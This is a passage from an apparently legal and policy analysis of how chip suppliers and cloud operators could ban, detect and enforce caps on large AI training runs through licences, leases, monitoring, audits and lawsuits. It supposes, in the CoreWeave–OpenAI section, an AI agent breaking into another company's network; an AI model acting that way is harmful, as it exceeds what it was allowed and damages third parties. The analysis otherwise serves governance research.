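Software gives a chip supplier more control, because the supplier can sell the chip but only license the program that makes it work. Nvidia does this with its GeForce graphics cards for gamers, which need a *driver*, a program that lets the computer use them. Under Nvidia's licence, the hardware "is sold" and the software "is only licensed". Since late 2017, the licence has also stated that the driver is "not licensed for datacenter deployment, except that blockchain processing in a datacenter is permitted". This let cryptocurrency miners keep using the cards in data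 centres but barred AI developers from doing so.

Nvidia's driver licence binds later owners of a card in practice, although it isn't legally attached to the card. The licence is non-transferable, so someone who buys a used card and downloads the driver has to accept Nvidia's terms themselves. Those terms ban commercial hosting with the driver. The licence ends automatically on any breach, and the user must then destroy every copy of the driver.

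Nvidia said it banned the cards from data centres because it hadn't designed them for constant use in crowded server racks. The ban also protected a large price difference. The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) compared a top gaming card at $699 with a data-centre card at over $9,000. Nvidia gave The Register no firm definition of a data centre, saying only that data centres were typically larger installations serving many users. It said it didn't intend to stop research below that scale and would discuss other cases individually, so a company in doubt would have to ask its sales department.

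Nvidia enforced the ban at least once, against the Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017) reproduces a machine translation of Sakura's notice to its customers. Nvidia had written to Sakura claiming that downloading the new driver onto its servers infringed copyright. On 21 December 2017, Sakura stopped offering new servers with Nvidia's Titan X cards, which used the same driver, while it consulted experts. It continued to offer servers with Nvidia's data-centre cards.

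Enforcement since then seems to have been patchy. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a start-up founder asked why other companies were openly renting out GeForce cards. The reply confirmed that the licence forbids this but didn't explain why those companies were doing it. Cloudzy's *GPU VPS ホスティング*, a Japanese sales page from 2026, still advertises servers with GeForce cards set up for AI work, though Cloudzy may have Nvidia's permission. No court is known to have ruled on the clause.

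Frontier developers mostly use Nvidia's data-centre chips, so the GeForce ban does not stop them. Nvidia could instead put a training limit in its licences for those chips. Its enterprise software licence is already non-transferable and lasts for a limited term (Nvidia, 2026). But a new limit would apply only to customers who accepted the new terms, and a developer might keep using an older driver for as long as that driver supported its chips.

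A limit on training size would also fit copyright law less well than a ban on data-centre use. Installing a driver on a server makes a copy, which copyright controls, whereas the size of a training run concerns what the customer does with that copy afterwards. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states held that players who used forbidden software to automate a game had broken their contract but hadn't infringed copyright, because the ban had nothing to do with copying. Nvidia could best argue that the oversized run ended the licence automatically, so any copy the customer made later was unauthorised.

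### Leasing the chips

A supplier keeps more control over its chips if it leases them instead of selling them, because it remains the owner while the customer uses them for an agreed period. The lease can forbid large training runs, require the supplier's consent before anyone else uses the chips, and let the supplier take them back after a breach. A customer that tries to sell leased chips usually can't pass on ownership, because it doesn't own them. The supplier should also keep its patent rights in the chips, since a sale would exhaust those rights but a lease should not.

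A cloud provider's customers don't own the chips they use, so they can't resell them. At Abilene, for example, Oracle planned to own the chips and could restrict OpenAI's use of them by contract. Nvidia couldn't rely on ownership to restrict either company, because it would have sold the chips to Oracle. To keep that power, Nvidia would have to lease them to Oracle instead.

The lease also has to be genuine. American law treats some leases as sales on credit, for example if the customer can't cancel and can buy the chips at the end for a dollar. The customer is then effectively the owner, and the supplier has only a lender's claim on the chips. The supplier could still sue the customer for breaking the training limit, but someone who later bought the chips from the customer wouldn't have to observe it. Even under a genuine lease, the supplier may lose its chips if the customer deals in such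 equipment and sells them to an innocent buyer.

IBM used leases to control what customers did with its machines long before AI. In the 1930s, it leased out its tabulating machines, which processed data on punched cards, on the condition that customers use only IBM's cards. The Supreme Court held in 1936 that this condition broke antitrust law, and a 1956 settlement with the government required IBM to offer its machines for sale as well. A lease term limiting AI training wouldn't force customers to buy anything else, so it might survive a similar challenge. But a supplier that leased all its chips would have to pay to make them long before the rent came in, and would bear the loss if newer chips made them obsolete.

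## Finding out whether a customer is breaking the ban

An operator can stop a forbidden training run only if it finds out before the run ends, and a large run may last just days or weeks. The operator usually can't read the customer's code or data, but it can often tell from its billing and maintenance records whether its machines are training a model and roughly how much computing they have done.

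### What the operator's own records reveal

Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud providers and studied the privacy policies of companies including AWS and CoreWeave to find out what providers already record. The table combines their findings with what landlords and colocation companies can measure:

| Record | Who normally has it | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Any operator, for its direct customers | Who is behind an account | Customers can give false details |
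| Chips reserved and hours used | Cloud provider | The most computing the customer could have done | Silent on what the chips computed |
| Power draw | Landlord, for the building; colocation company, for each customer; cloud provider, for each machine | How busy the chips are, and in what pattern | Other heavy work can look similar |
| Volume of network traffic | Cloud provider; colocation company, if it runs the network | Which machines are working together | Silent on what they exchange |
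| Activity counters on the chips | Some cloud providers | How much of the chips' speed the customer used | The customer may control the software that reads them |
| Code, training data and model settings | Customer | Almost everything the ban depends on | The operator normally can't see them |

Billing records are the most trustworthy of these because the provider produces them itself. Activity counters are less trustworthy because a customer that rents a *bare-metal* server runs all the software on it, so the provider may have to rely on readings the customer supplies.

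A landlord with only an electricity meter can calculate an upper limit on how much computing a tenant has done. At the speeds assumed earlier for Ellendale, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses roughly 28 gigawatt-hours. If a tenant with similar chips has drawn only 10 gigawatt-hours since it moved in, it can't have completed such a run there. But the 150-megawatt building would use 28 gigawatt-hours in about eight days of any heavy work, and after that the landlord can't rule out a run this way.

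### Estimating the total

Heim and colleagues describe two ways for a cloud provider to estimate how much computing a customer has done. The simpler one converts chip-hours into operations using an assumption about how busy the chips were, and the more precise one uses measurements instead.

Suppose a customer has used 69 million chip-hours on chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second. Running at full speed, the chips would have performed 2.5×10^26 operations, so the provider knows the total is no higher. If the activity counters put utilisation between 35 and 45 per cent, that narrows the total to between about 0.9×10^26 and 1.1×10^26, but a cap of 10^26 falls in the middle of that range. The customer may also have spent some of those operations on inference, which wouldn't count towards the cap.

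The provider should track how fast a customer is using computing power, as well as the total used. The rate shows on the first day whether the customer could reach the cap within weeks, so the provider can ask early what the customer is doing.

### Telling training from inference

A provider can first check how many chips each customer uses. A customer with tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is far more likely than others to be training a large model, and the provider can ignore almost everybody else. Heim and colleagues would then look for other signs of a large training run: fairly constant use of the chips, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic to or from the internet. They suggest that providers record how known workloads behave on their largest clusters and use those recordings to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts new workloads into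 categories. The provider would also ask customers what they were running, compare their answers with the classifier's results, and investigate any mismatch.

Power draw can help identify training over both long and short periods. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training uses a sustained high level of power, while demand from inference varies with users' requests. Within each second or so, however, a training run's power draw typically rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results.

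The number format is a less reliable clue to whether a customer is training a model or running inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have trained large models in the low-precision formats sometimes associated with inference.

Three experiments from 2026 suggest that classifiers can recognise ordinary training quite well. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested a classifier that used nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Over about 1,400 runs on nine models of chip, it was 98.2 per cent accurate and mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training. The largest machine tested had only eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands. But training was easier to recognise when several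 chips shared the work, which is encouraging for larger clusters.

The other two experiments used only measurements of electrical power, so they didn't depend on the chips' own reports. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. His classifier could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it hadn't seen before.

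A landlord or colocation company is more likely to have one meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter taking at least two readings a second. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. They haven't tested it on a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar power cycle also triggers it.

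With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute period, a building that never trained anything would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. An operator should treat a single alarm as a reason to keep watching, and look for a persistent pattern before it accuses anyone. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if the provider was going to report customers to a regulator. An operator should be just as cautious about cutting off a paying customer.

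Detection is less reliable when a customer disguises its work, although disguise can be expensive. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a full day of monitoring still caught most disguised runs. These classifiers detect training of any size, so the provider also needs the estimate of total computing to judge a run's size.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as the methods converge, and reinforcement learning already blurs the distinction.

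### What operators have promised not to see

Cloud providers have deliberately made it hard for themselves to look at customers' work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google encrypt stored data and let customers keep their own encryption keys (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*). All three also offer *confidential computing*, in which the hardware keeps the provider from reading data even while the chips are processing it. In Amazon's version, staff can do maintenance only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

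The companies have also made contractual promises. Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent, except where the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default. Google's terms are less explicit, and let it process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. Amazon also reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of its acceptable use policy. It could examine a customer's chip-hours, but reading the customer's training code without permission would probably break its promise.

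These protections don't hide most of the useful evidence. A provider still knows how many chips it rented out and how much power they drew, even if it can't read the data on them. Microsoft, for example, relied on its own business records when it reviewed an Israeli military customer in 2025. A provider would also struggle to get customers to accept more intrusive checks, because a developer's weights may be its most valuable asset and several cloud providers train competing models.

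Confidential computing might eventually help enforce a ban. Heim and colleagues explain that its hardware could let a customer prove one fact about a training run, such as how much computing it took, without revealing anything else. The method needed further development when they wrote in 2024, and a provider would still have to make sure the proof covered the whole run.

### US communications law and EU data protection

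Two US statutes are most relevant to a provider that wants to look at a customer's data. The Wiretap Act restricts intercepting the contents of communications in transit, which could include data passing between a customer's machines. The Stored Communications Act restricts accessing or disclosing stored communications. Both statutes treat contents more strictly than records about a customer's use. Power readings and counts of chip-hours are not contents, and a landlord reading its own electricity meter is outside both statutes.

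Providers also have broad exceptions. The Wiretap Act lets a provider's staff intercept communications when this is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property. The provider could argue that enforcing its contract protects its rights, but a court might not accept that the provider needed to read the contents if it could have used billing records to find out whether the customer was breaking the ban. The Stored Communications Act's ban on unauthorised access doesn't cover access that the provider itself authorises.

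A separate statute on *pen registers* covers records of where communications come from and go to. It has similar exceptions for operating the service and preventing abuse.

Consent is the safest exception to rely on. A contract could state that the customer consents to the provider collecting usage, power and traffic records to check compliance with the training limit. Some states require every party to a communication to consent before anyone intercepts it, but the customer is probably the only party when its own machines exchange data.

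The Stored Communications Act matters more when the provider wants to disclose what it found. A provider that serves the public generally can't disclose the contents of a customer's stored communications to anyone without consent or another exception. It may give other customer records, such as chip-hours used, to a private auditor or another company if its contract allows. It faces tighter limits on volunteering those records to the government, with exceptions for consent, emergencies that threaten life and protecting the provider's own rights. An operator that wants to report breaches to a regulator should therefore get the customer's permission in the contract.

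EU data protection law applies to information about identifiable people. That includes the names and account activity of a customer's engineers, but seldom a company's chip-hours or a building's power draw. An operator can probably justify using the engineers' data to enforce a contract, provided it tells them and collects no more than it needs.

Searching the training data would be much harder to justify. The data may contain personal information, which a cloud provider normally handles as a *processor*, acting only on the customer's documented instructions. If the provider searched the data for its own purposes, it would count as a *controller* for that search and need its own legal basis.

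### When a provider's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but it can apply if the company is acting as the government's agent. Lu asks when a cloud provider that monitors AI training would count as the government's agent.

American courts use several tests to decide whether a company that carries out a search is acting as a government agent. Some depend on whether the government knew about the search and whether the company mainly intended to help the government, and others on whether the government compelled the search. Most of the cases concern companies that scan their services for images of child sexual abuse. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), a federal appeals court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent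 business purpose for scanning. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), another federal appeals court distinguished a duty to report images that a company already knew about from a duty to look for them. Google had only the first duty, so it wasn't a government agent.

By this reasoning, a provider that checks for breaches of its own training limit is probably acting for itself. Lu thinks providers could point to their interest in enforcing their terms, and that even the reporting rule the US government proposed in 2024 wouldn't have made them government agents. That would change if a law required them to inspect encrypted data or training code, which there is no public record of them doing for their own purposes. A provider that adopts a ban should therefore write down its business reasons at the time, particularly if a government has encouraged the ban.

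Lu also distinguishes usage records from customers' data. Customers probably have no constitutional protection for records of how much computing they buy, because they reveal this to the provider in the ordinary course of business. She argues that they do have protection for encrypted data, though the legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption can't create it. Courts disagree about whether customers give up this protection by accepting a provider's terms, and Lu found no clause in the terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google that clearly waives it.

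The Fourth Amendment is a secondary concern for most private bans. It might keep evidence out of a criminal trial, but training a large model isn't usually a crime, and the amendment wouldn't stop an operator from using its own records to sue a customer for breach of contract.

### Making the customer report

An operator that can't see the whole run can require the customer to report it. Advance notice is the most useful kind of report because the operator can object before the computing starts. It also helps an honest customer, which can learn of any objection before it spends millions of dollars. But it reveals the customer's plans to a company that may be a competitor, so the customer might reasonably insist that only a small compliance team or an outside lawyer receives the notice.

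A cheaper method is certification, in which an officer of the customer signs a statement of how much computing a run has used, including on other suppliers' machines. This depends on the officer's honesty, but lying in a signed certificate is riskier than saying nothing, because a deliberately false certificate may amount to fraud, and contractual limits on liability often don't protect a party that commits fraud.

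Logs make it possible to check what the officer signed. The operator already has records of its own machines, but it must require the customer to keep records of computing done elsewhere. The fallback formula in the sample cap can fill any gaps in these records.

A third-party auditor can examine records that the customer would never show the operator, such as invoices from other suppliers, and tell the operator only whether the customer exceeded the cap. Software companies have used audit clauses for years to check that customers aren't using more copies than they paid for. Oracle's standard licence terms, for example, let it audit a customer on 45 days' notice. That notice period would be too long here, because a run of 10^26 FLOP can finish in less time.

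Providers can identify related accounts through *know-your-customer* checks, which banks use to establish who their clients are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud providers to verify the identity of anyone using more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report high-risk customers. A provider could verify identities and keep records by contract without waiting for a law. If it also establishes who ultimately owns each customer, it can add together the computing used by several subsidiaries of the same developer. This is manageable because few customers buy enough computing to need these checks. However, the checks don't reveal what a customer is running.

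A clause combining these tools might read:

> (1) At least 30 days before using the Services for a run whose Total Training Compute may exceed 10^25 operations, Customer shall tell Provider the expected total, the dates and every other supplier involved. (2) Each month during the run, and within 14 days after it ends, an officer of Customer shall certify the total so far. (3) Customer shall keep records sufficient to calculate the total, including other suppliers' invoices, for three years. (4) Once a year, or at any time if Provider reasonably suspects a breach, an independent auditor may inspect those records on five days' notice. The auditor shall tell Provider only whether Customer has complied with the training limit and this clause. (5) Customer consents to Provider using identity, usage, power and network records, but not the contents of Customer's data, to check compliance. (6) A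 false certificate or a refusal to admit the auditor is a material breach.

The notice threshold is a tenth of the cap, so the provider hears about runs before they come close to breaching it. A landlord would need its tenant to collect the same notices and certificates from the tenant's own customers.

### When one operator sees a third of the run

Suppose a developer trains a model on three clouds in turn, using 5×10^25 FLOP on each. The third provider's contract contains the sample cap of 10^26 FLOP, which counts computing done elsewhere. The model has already had 10^26 FLOP of training when it reaches the third provider, so any further training there breaches the contract.

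The third provider's records show 50,000 chips in use for 29 days, or about 35 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is 5×10^25 FLOP, half the cap. A classifier would probably identify the work as training. The provider might also notice that a terabyte of data arrived on the first day. That is about the size of a 500-billion-parameter model's weights, but it could equally be training data. The provider's own records don't prove that the run began elsewhere.

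If the developer is honest, it will declare an expected total of 1.5×10^26 FLOP, and the provider can refuse the job before it begins. If the developer instead falsely declares a new run of 5×10^25 FLOP, its statement will match everything the provider can measure.

The provider may not become suspicious until the developer releases the model. A research group such as Epoch AI might then estimate that training it took about 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Such an estimate is too rough to prove a breach, but it should be enough to justify an audit.

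The auditor would find invoices for about 104 million chip-hours across the three providers. That comes to 1.5×10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation and 1.1×10^26 at 30 per cent. The developer would therefore have exceeded the cap unless utilisation was below about 27 per cent or much of the work wasn't training. If the developer withheld the other two providers' invoices, the auditor could look in the developer's accounts for the payments, which would total about $139 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

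The providers could find the breach earlier by comparing records. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a run split among providers will be hard to detect unless they share information. Heim and colleagues suggest a system for sharing it without exposing customers' secrets. For example, providers could report each customer's identity and total computing use to an independent body, which would warn a provider only when the customer's combined total passed the cap. The providers would need their customers' consent, and they would have to be careful about competition law because they compete for the customers whose information they would be sharing.

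Heim and colleagues also point out that splitting a run between providers becomes less practical as the run grows, because the customer needs more providers and few companies can supply computing on that scale. But a run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP would need only two providers, even if each allowed no more than 10^26 FLOP on its own machines.

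## Cutting off a customer and going to court

An operator with good evidence of a forbidden run could try to stop it by suspending the customer's access, ending the contract, asking a court for an order or suing for money. A landlord could evict the tenant. Some of these remedies take months longer than others, and a large cluster can do a lot of training in that time.

Suppose a customer uses 200,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. The cluster performs 8×10^19 operations per second, or about 7×10^24 a day, so it completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The waits in this table are only typical ones:

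| Remedy | Typical wait | FLOP performed during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Up to a day | Up to 7×10^24 |
| Termination for breach | 30 days to cure | 2×10^26 |
| Termination on notice | 90 days | 6×10^26 |
| Temporary court order | A day to two weeks | 7×10^24 to 10^26 |
| Damages | A year or more | The whole run |
| Eviction | Two to six months | 4×10^26 to 1.2×10^27 |

### Suspension: Parler and Amazon

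On 10 January 2021, four days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS suspended service to Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives. AWS had told Parler several times that users' posts violated AWS's acceptable use policy, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Rejects Parler’s Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*. Parler sued on 11 January.

Parler asked the court to make AWS restore its hosting while the case went on. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) lists claims for breach of contract, antitrust violations, and wrongful interference with Parler's business. Parler argued that the contract gave it 30 days to fix any breach. One clause did, but the next let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend as soon as it determined that Parler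 was in breach. Parler didn't deny hosting posts that broke the policy, so Judge Barbara Rothstein thought it unlikely to win the contract claim.

She refused the order on 21 January. She also rejected any suggestion that fairness or the public interest favoured making AWS host "abusive, violent content", according to Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler’s request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services*. The lawsuit could continue, but by then Parler had been without AWS for 11 days. It had only a bare-bones web presence through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). It relaunched in mid-February.

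A cloud provider with similar terms could stop a forbidden training run first and argue about it afterwards. It would probably face a harder case than AWS did, because a developer accused of exceeding a FLOP cap would dispute the count, and a judge might have more sympathy for ordinary research than for threats of violence. Standard terms usually limit the damages a provider would owe for wrongly cutting off a customer.

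### Suspending part of a service: Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A provider can also switch off only the services involved in the breach. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, began a review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including records of how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, as Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians*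 (2025) also reported.

Microsoft acted against a government customer without a court order, which suggests that a large provider will sometimes enforce a use restriction even when doing so is commercially and politically awkward. But the announcement came on 25 September, 50 days after the article. The unit appears to have moved the surveillance data out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Guardian's intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS.

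A developer could leave even faster, because it can copy a terabyte of model weights out of a data centre in minutes or hours. It would still need another cluster to continue the run, whereas the Israeli unit mainly needed storage.

A provider might be tempted to keep the weights so that the customer can't resume training elsewhere. This would be risky, because cloud contracts generally leave ownership of the data with the customer, and withholding it could give the customer a claim of its own. A narrower suspension clause might read:

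> If Provider reasonably believes that Customer is exceeding the training limit, Provider may suspend the run on 24 hours' notice stating its evidence. Customer may download its data during the suspension. At Customer's request, an independent expert named in this Agreement shall decide within five days whether Customer has exceeded the limit. If the expert finds no breach, Provider shall restore the service, refund the fees for the lost time and extend the term by the same period.

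The refund discourages the provider from suspending service over a single false alarm. The five-day deadline also protects the customer, which would otherwise have to ask a judge to restore its service, as Parler did without success.

### What CoreWeave could do to OpenAI

The contract that CoreWeave signed with OpenAI in 2025 forbids CoreWeave to suspend the service without OpenAI's agreement, except in four situations:

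- a law-enforcement order, subpoena or injunction expressly requires it
- a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand
- an event outside CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster, prevents it from performing
- OpenAI fails to pay a bill that it doesn't dispute in good faith

The list doesn't include exceeding a training cap. When a court or regulator requires a suspension, CoreWeave must tell OpenAI immediately, unless the law forbids it, and keep the suspension as short as possible. If a court or law-enforcement agency ordered the suspension, CoreWeave must also cooperate with reasonable requests to help OpenAI challenge the order.

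CoreWeave would therefore have to terminate, which it could do if the cap was in an order form. After CoreWeave gave notice of the breach, OpenAI would have a set number of days to cure it (the number is redacted). OpenAI would get more time if it had started to fix the problem, was still making its best efforts, and could finish within a second period, also redacted. The run might end before the cure period did, as it might under CoreWeave's own lease at Ellendale.

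Even if CoreWeave terminates the contract, it must keep providing the service during a "Termination Period" so that OpenAI can move elsewhere, and must give at least two weeks' notice of when that period will end. CoreWeave redacted the period's minimum and maximum lengths. The cap would still apply during this period, but CoreWeave would already have used its main remedy, termination. A better clause would let OpenAI use the chips during the period for inference and for moving its data, but forbid further training of any model already over the cap.

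The contract treats unlawful use the same way as a violation of the acceptable use policy. If an AI agent that OpenAI was running on CoreWeave's chips broke into another company's network, CoreWeave couldn't suspend or terminate on that ground alone. It could claim an indemnity if the victim sued CoreWeave, and could suspend the service if a court or regulator required it to.

### Ending a contract on notice: SpaceX and Anthropic

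An operator that can end a contract without giving a reason doesn't have to prove that the customer broke a ban. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in May 2026 to supply Anthropic with computing power from its Colossus data centres. Musk's public statements about the agreement differ from the terms the companies filed with the US securities regulator.

In its first public prospectus, dated 20 May, SpaceX said that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after starting at a lower rate, and that either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice (quoted in Willison, 2026). On 1 June, SpaceX amended the prospectus to say that this termination right began only "after the initial three-month period" (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

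Musk had described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice "thereafter" (CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*). Under the filed terms, three months plus 90 days' notice also comes to about 180 days, so he may have been counting both. Taken literally, his version would commit both sides for about 270 days. The prospectus is better evidence, since American law makes a company liable to investors for material errors in it.

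Musk also claimed a right to cut Anthropic off on safety grounds, writing in a post that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison (2026), *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). The companies' press release didn't mention this right, and it is unclear whether the contract does, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*. Outsiders can't check because SpaceX hasn't filed the agreements. SpaceX told the regulator that it didn't have to file them, partly because either party could leave on 90 days' notice "without adverse contractual consequences" (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

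If the contract contains Musk's wording, SpaceX would have trouble relying on it in court. A judge would have to decide what counts as harming humanity, and whether SpaceX's view settled the question. Willison presumes Musk would decide. Since Musk's company also trains a competing model, Anthropic could argue that he was using safety as an excuse. Under the terms filed in June, SpaceX hardly needed the clause, because it could leave for any reason after a few months.

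The companies have since made it harder to leave. According to Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October, it will spend up to $120.5 billion, at a rate of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can use the 90-day exit until the initial period ends, in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. If SpaceX had decided in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were dangerous, it couldn't have used the notice clause to get any machines back until about April, or the rest until about June. A safety clause, if there is one, would be much more valuable under these terms. In mid-November, Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) said that nobody had reported a cancellation notice.

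A customer can also do a lot of computing in ninety days. The 200,000-chip cluster in the table would perform about 6×10^26 FLOP in that time, enough for six runs at the cap. SpaceX's June prospectus gave the number of chips as about 325,000, which would perform about 10^27 FLOP at the same assumed speed. For notice to work as a safety measure, an operator would have to forbid large new runs as soon as it gave notice.

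SpaceX can use its exit more easily than many operators. It told the regulator that it could easily redeploy the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. It negotiated a similar exit with Google that can take effect after December 2026 (Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, by contrast, are mostly non-cancellable unless one side commits a serious breach and doesn't correct it. To cancel such a contract, the supplier would have to prove a breach.

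### Asking a court to stop the run

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A cloud provider that can suspend a customer seldom needs one. It is more useful to a landlord, whose tenant controls the machines, or to a provider that has promised not to suspend customers. It can also cover training that the customer does on other suppliers' machines, if the contract also limits that training.

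American courts can grant a temporary order within a day or two in an emergency, and a preliminary injunction can then last until the trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest.

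Irreparable harm would be the difficult thing for an operator to prove. It helps that money can't easily make up for the harm from a dangerous model, but the operator has to show harm to itself, and a paying customer's training run may not cause it any. The operator could point to damage to its reputation or strain on its electrical equipment. The contract can also state that a breach would cause irreparable harm. Judges consider such a statement but aren't bound by it.

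The operator may also have to post a bond in case the order turns out to be wrong. If the 200,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, they cost $9.6 million a day, and a two-week stop would idle about $134 million of computing. The judge might set a bond of that size, or a larger one if the delay would hurt the customer's business.

English law is more favourable to an operator with a clearly worded ban. In *Doherty v Allman* (1878), the House of Lords said that when someone has promised not to do something specific, a court will normally hold them to it without asking whether a breach would cause any damage. This mostly helps the operator at the end of a case, because a judge considering a temporary order still weighs the risks to each side, and the operator usually has to promise to compensate the customer if it loses at trial.

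Under the OpenAI contract, an injunction could allow CoreWeave to suspend service, but only if it expressly required CoreWeave to do so. An order for OpenAI to stop the run wouldn't meet that condition, though OpenAI would still have to obey it or risk punishment for contempt of court.

### Why money is a weak remedy

Contract damages normally put the innocent party in the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise. An operator whose customer breaks a training ban has often lost nothing, because it has received its rent or fees and the chips work as well as before. Unless the training run damaged equipment or led someone else to sue the operator, a court might award only a token sum.

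A developer that expected to earn billions from its model could treat such a small award as a business expense. In England, *Attorney General v Blake* (2000) allows a court to take away the profit from a breach of contract in exceptional cases. The government used this remedy against a former intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union and later published his memoirs. American courts occasionally do something similar after a deliberate breach. An operator would be unwise to rely on either remedy, and would have trouble showing how much of a model's profit came from computing above the cap.

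The parties can instead agree in advance on the sum owed for a breach. American courts enforce such an agreement if the sum is a reasonable estimate of a loss that is hard to calculate, but not if it is a *penalty*. New York's highest court set out the test in *Truck Rent-A-Center v. Puritan Farms 2nd* (1977), where it upheld a dairy's promise to pay half the remaining rent if it ended a lease of milk trucks early. If a contract required a developer to pay $1 billion for exceeding 10^26 FLOP, and the operator expected to lose only the cost of an audit, a court would probably call the sum a penalty.

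An English court might well enforce a fixed charge for breaching the contract. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a parking company charged a driver £85 for overstaying the free period in a shopping-centre car park by nearly an hour. The company hadn't lost any money, but the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available and the amount wasn't out of all proportion to that interest. An operator could argue that it has a legitimate interest in not hosting dangerous training, and would want to record that interest in the contract.

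Limits on liability could also reduce an award. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI excludes lost revenue and indirect losses, and caps most other liability at a redacted amount, with exceptions that include "willful misconduct". That exception may not cover a deliberate breach of a training cap, because New York's highest court read a similar exception for "willful acts" narrowly in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994). It held that abandoning a contract to save money wasn't bad enough conduct to qualify. CoreWeave would have a stronger argument if OpenAI had also lied about the size of the training run.

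### Trespass and computer misuse

An operator might look for a stronger claim outside the contract, such as *trespass to chattels*, which means wrongfully interfering with somebody else's movable property, including chips. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former Intel employee had sent six mass emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff. Intel told him to stop, and he got round its attempts to block him. California's highest court ruled against Intel because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or impaired how they worked, and it didn't count the time staff lost reading them.

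A forbidden training run uses the chips as the manufacturer designed them to be used, so an operator in California would face the same objection. The operator would have a stronger claim once the customer had lost its right to use them. A former customer that kept 50,000 chips busy for a month would be depriving the owner of their use, which this branch of the law treats as harm. The claim wouldn't help a colocation company, because its customers own the machines.

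Liability under the federal computer-misuse statute also depends mainly on whether the customer still has access. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police sergeant who looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He had broken his department's rules, but the Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use that part of the database. It compared access to a gate that is either up (open) or down. The gate is up for a customer with a valid account, even one that runs a job its contract forbids. The court left open whether a contract alone can ever lower the gate.

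A provider can withdraw a customer's permission to use its computers by closing the account. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. A provider that had shut out a developer could rely on this ruling if the developer returned through a subsidiary's account or a borrowed password. The provider could sue for damages and an injunction if responding to the intrusion had cost it at least $5,000 within a year.

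### Why outsiders usually can't sue

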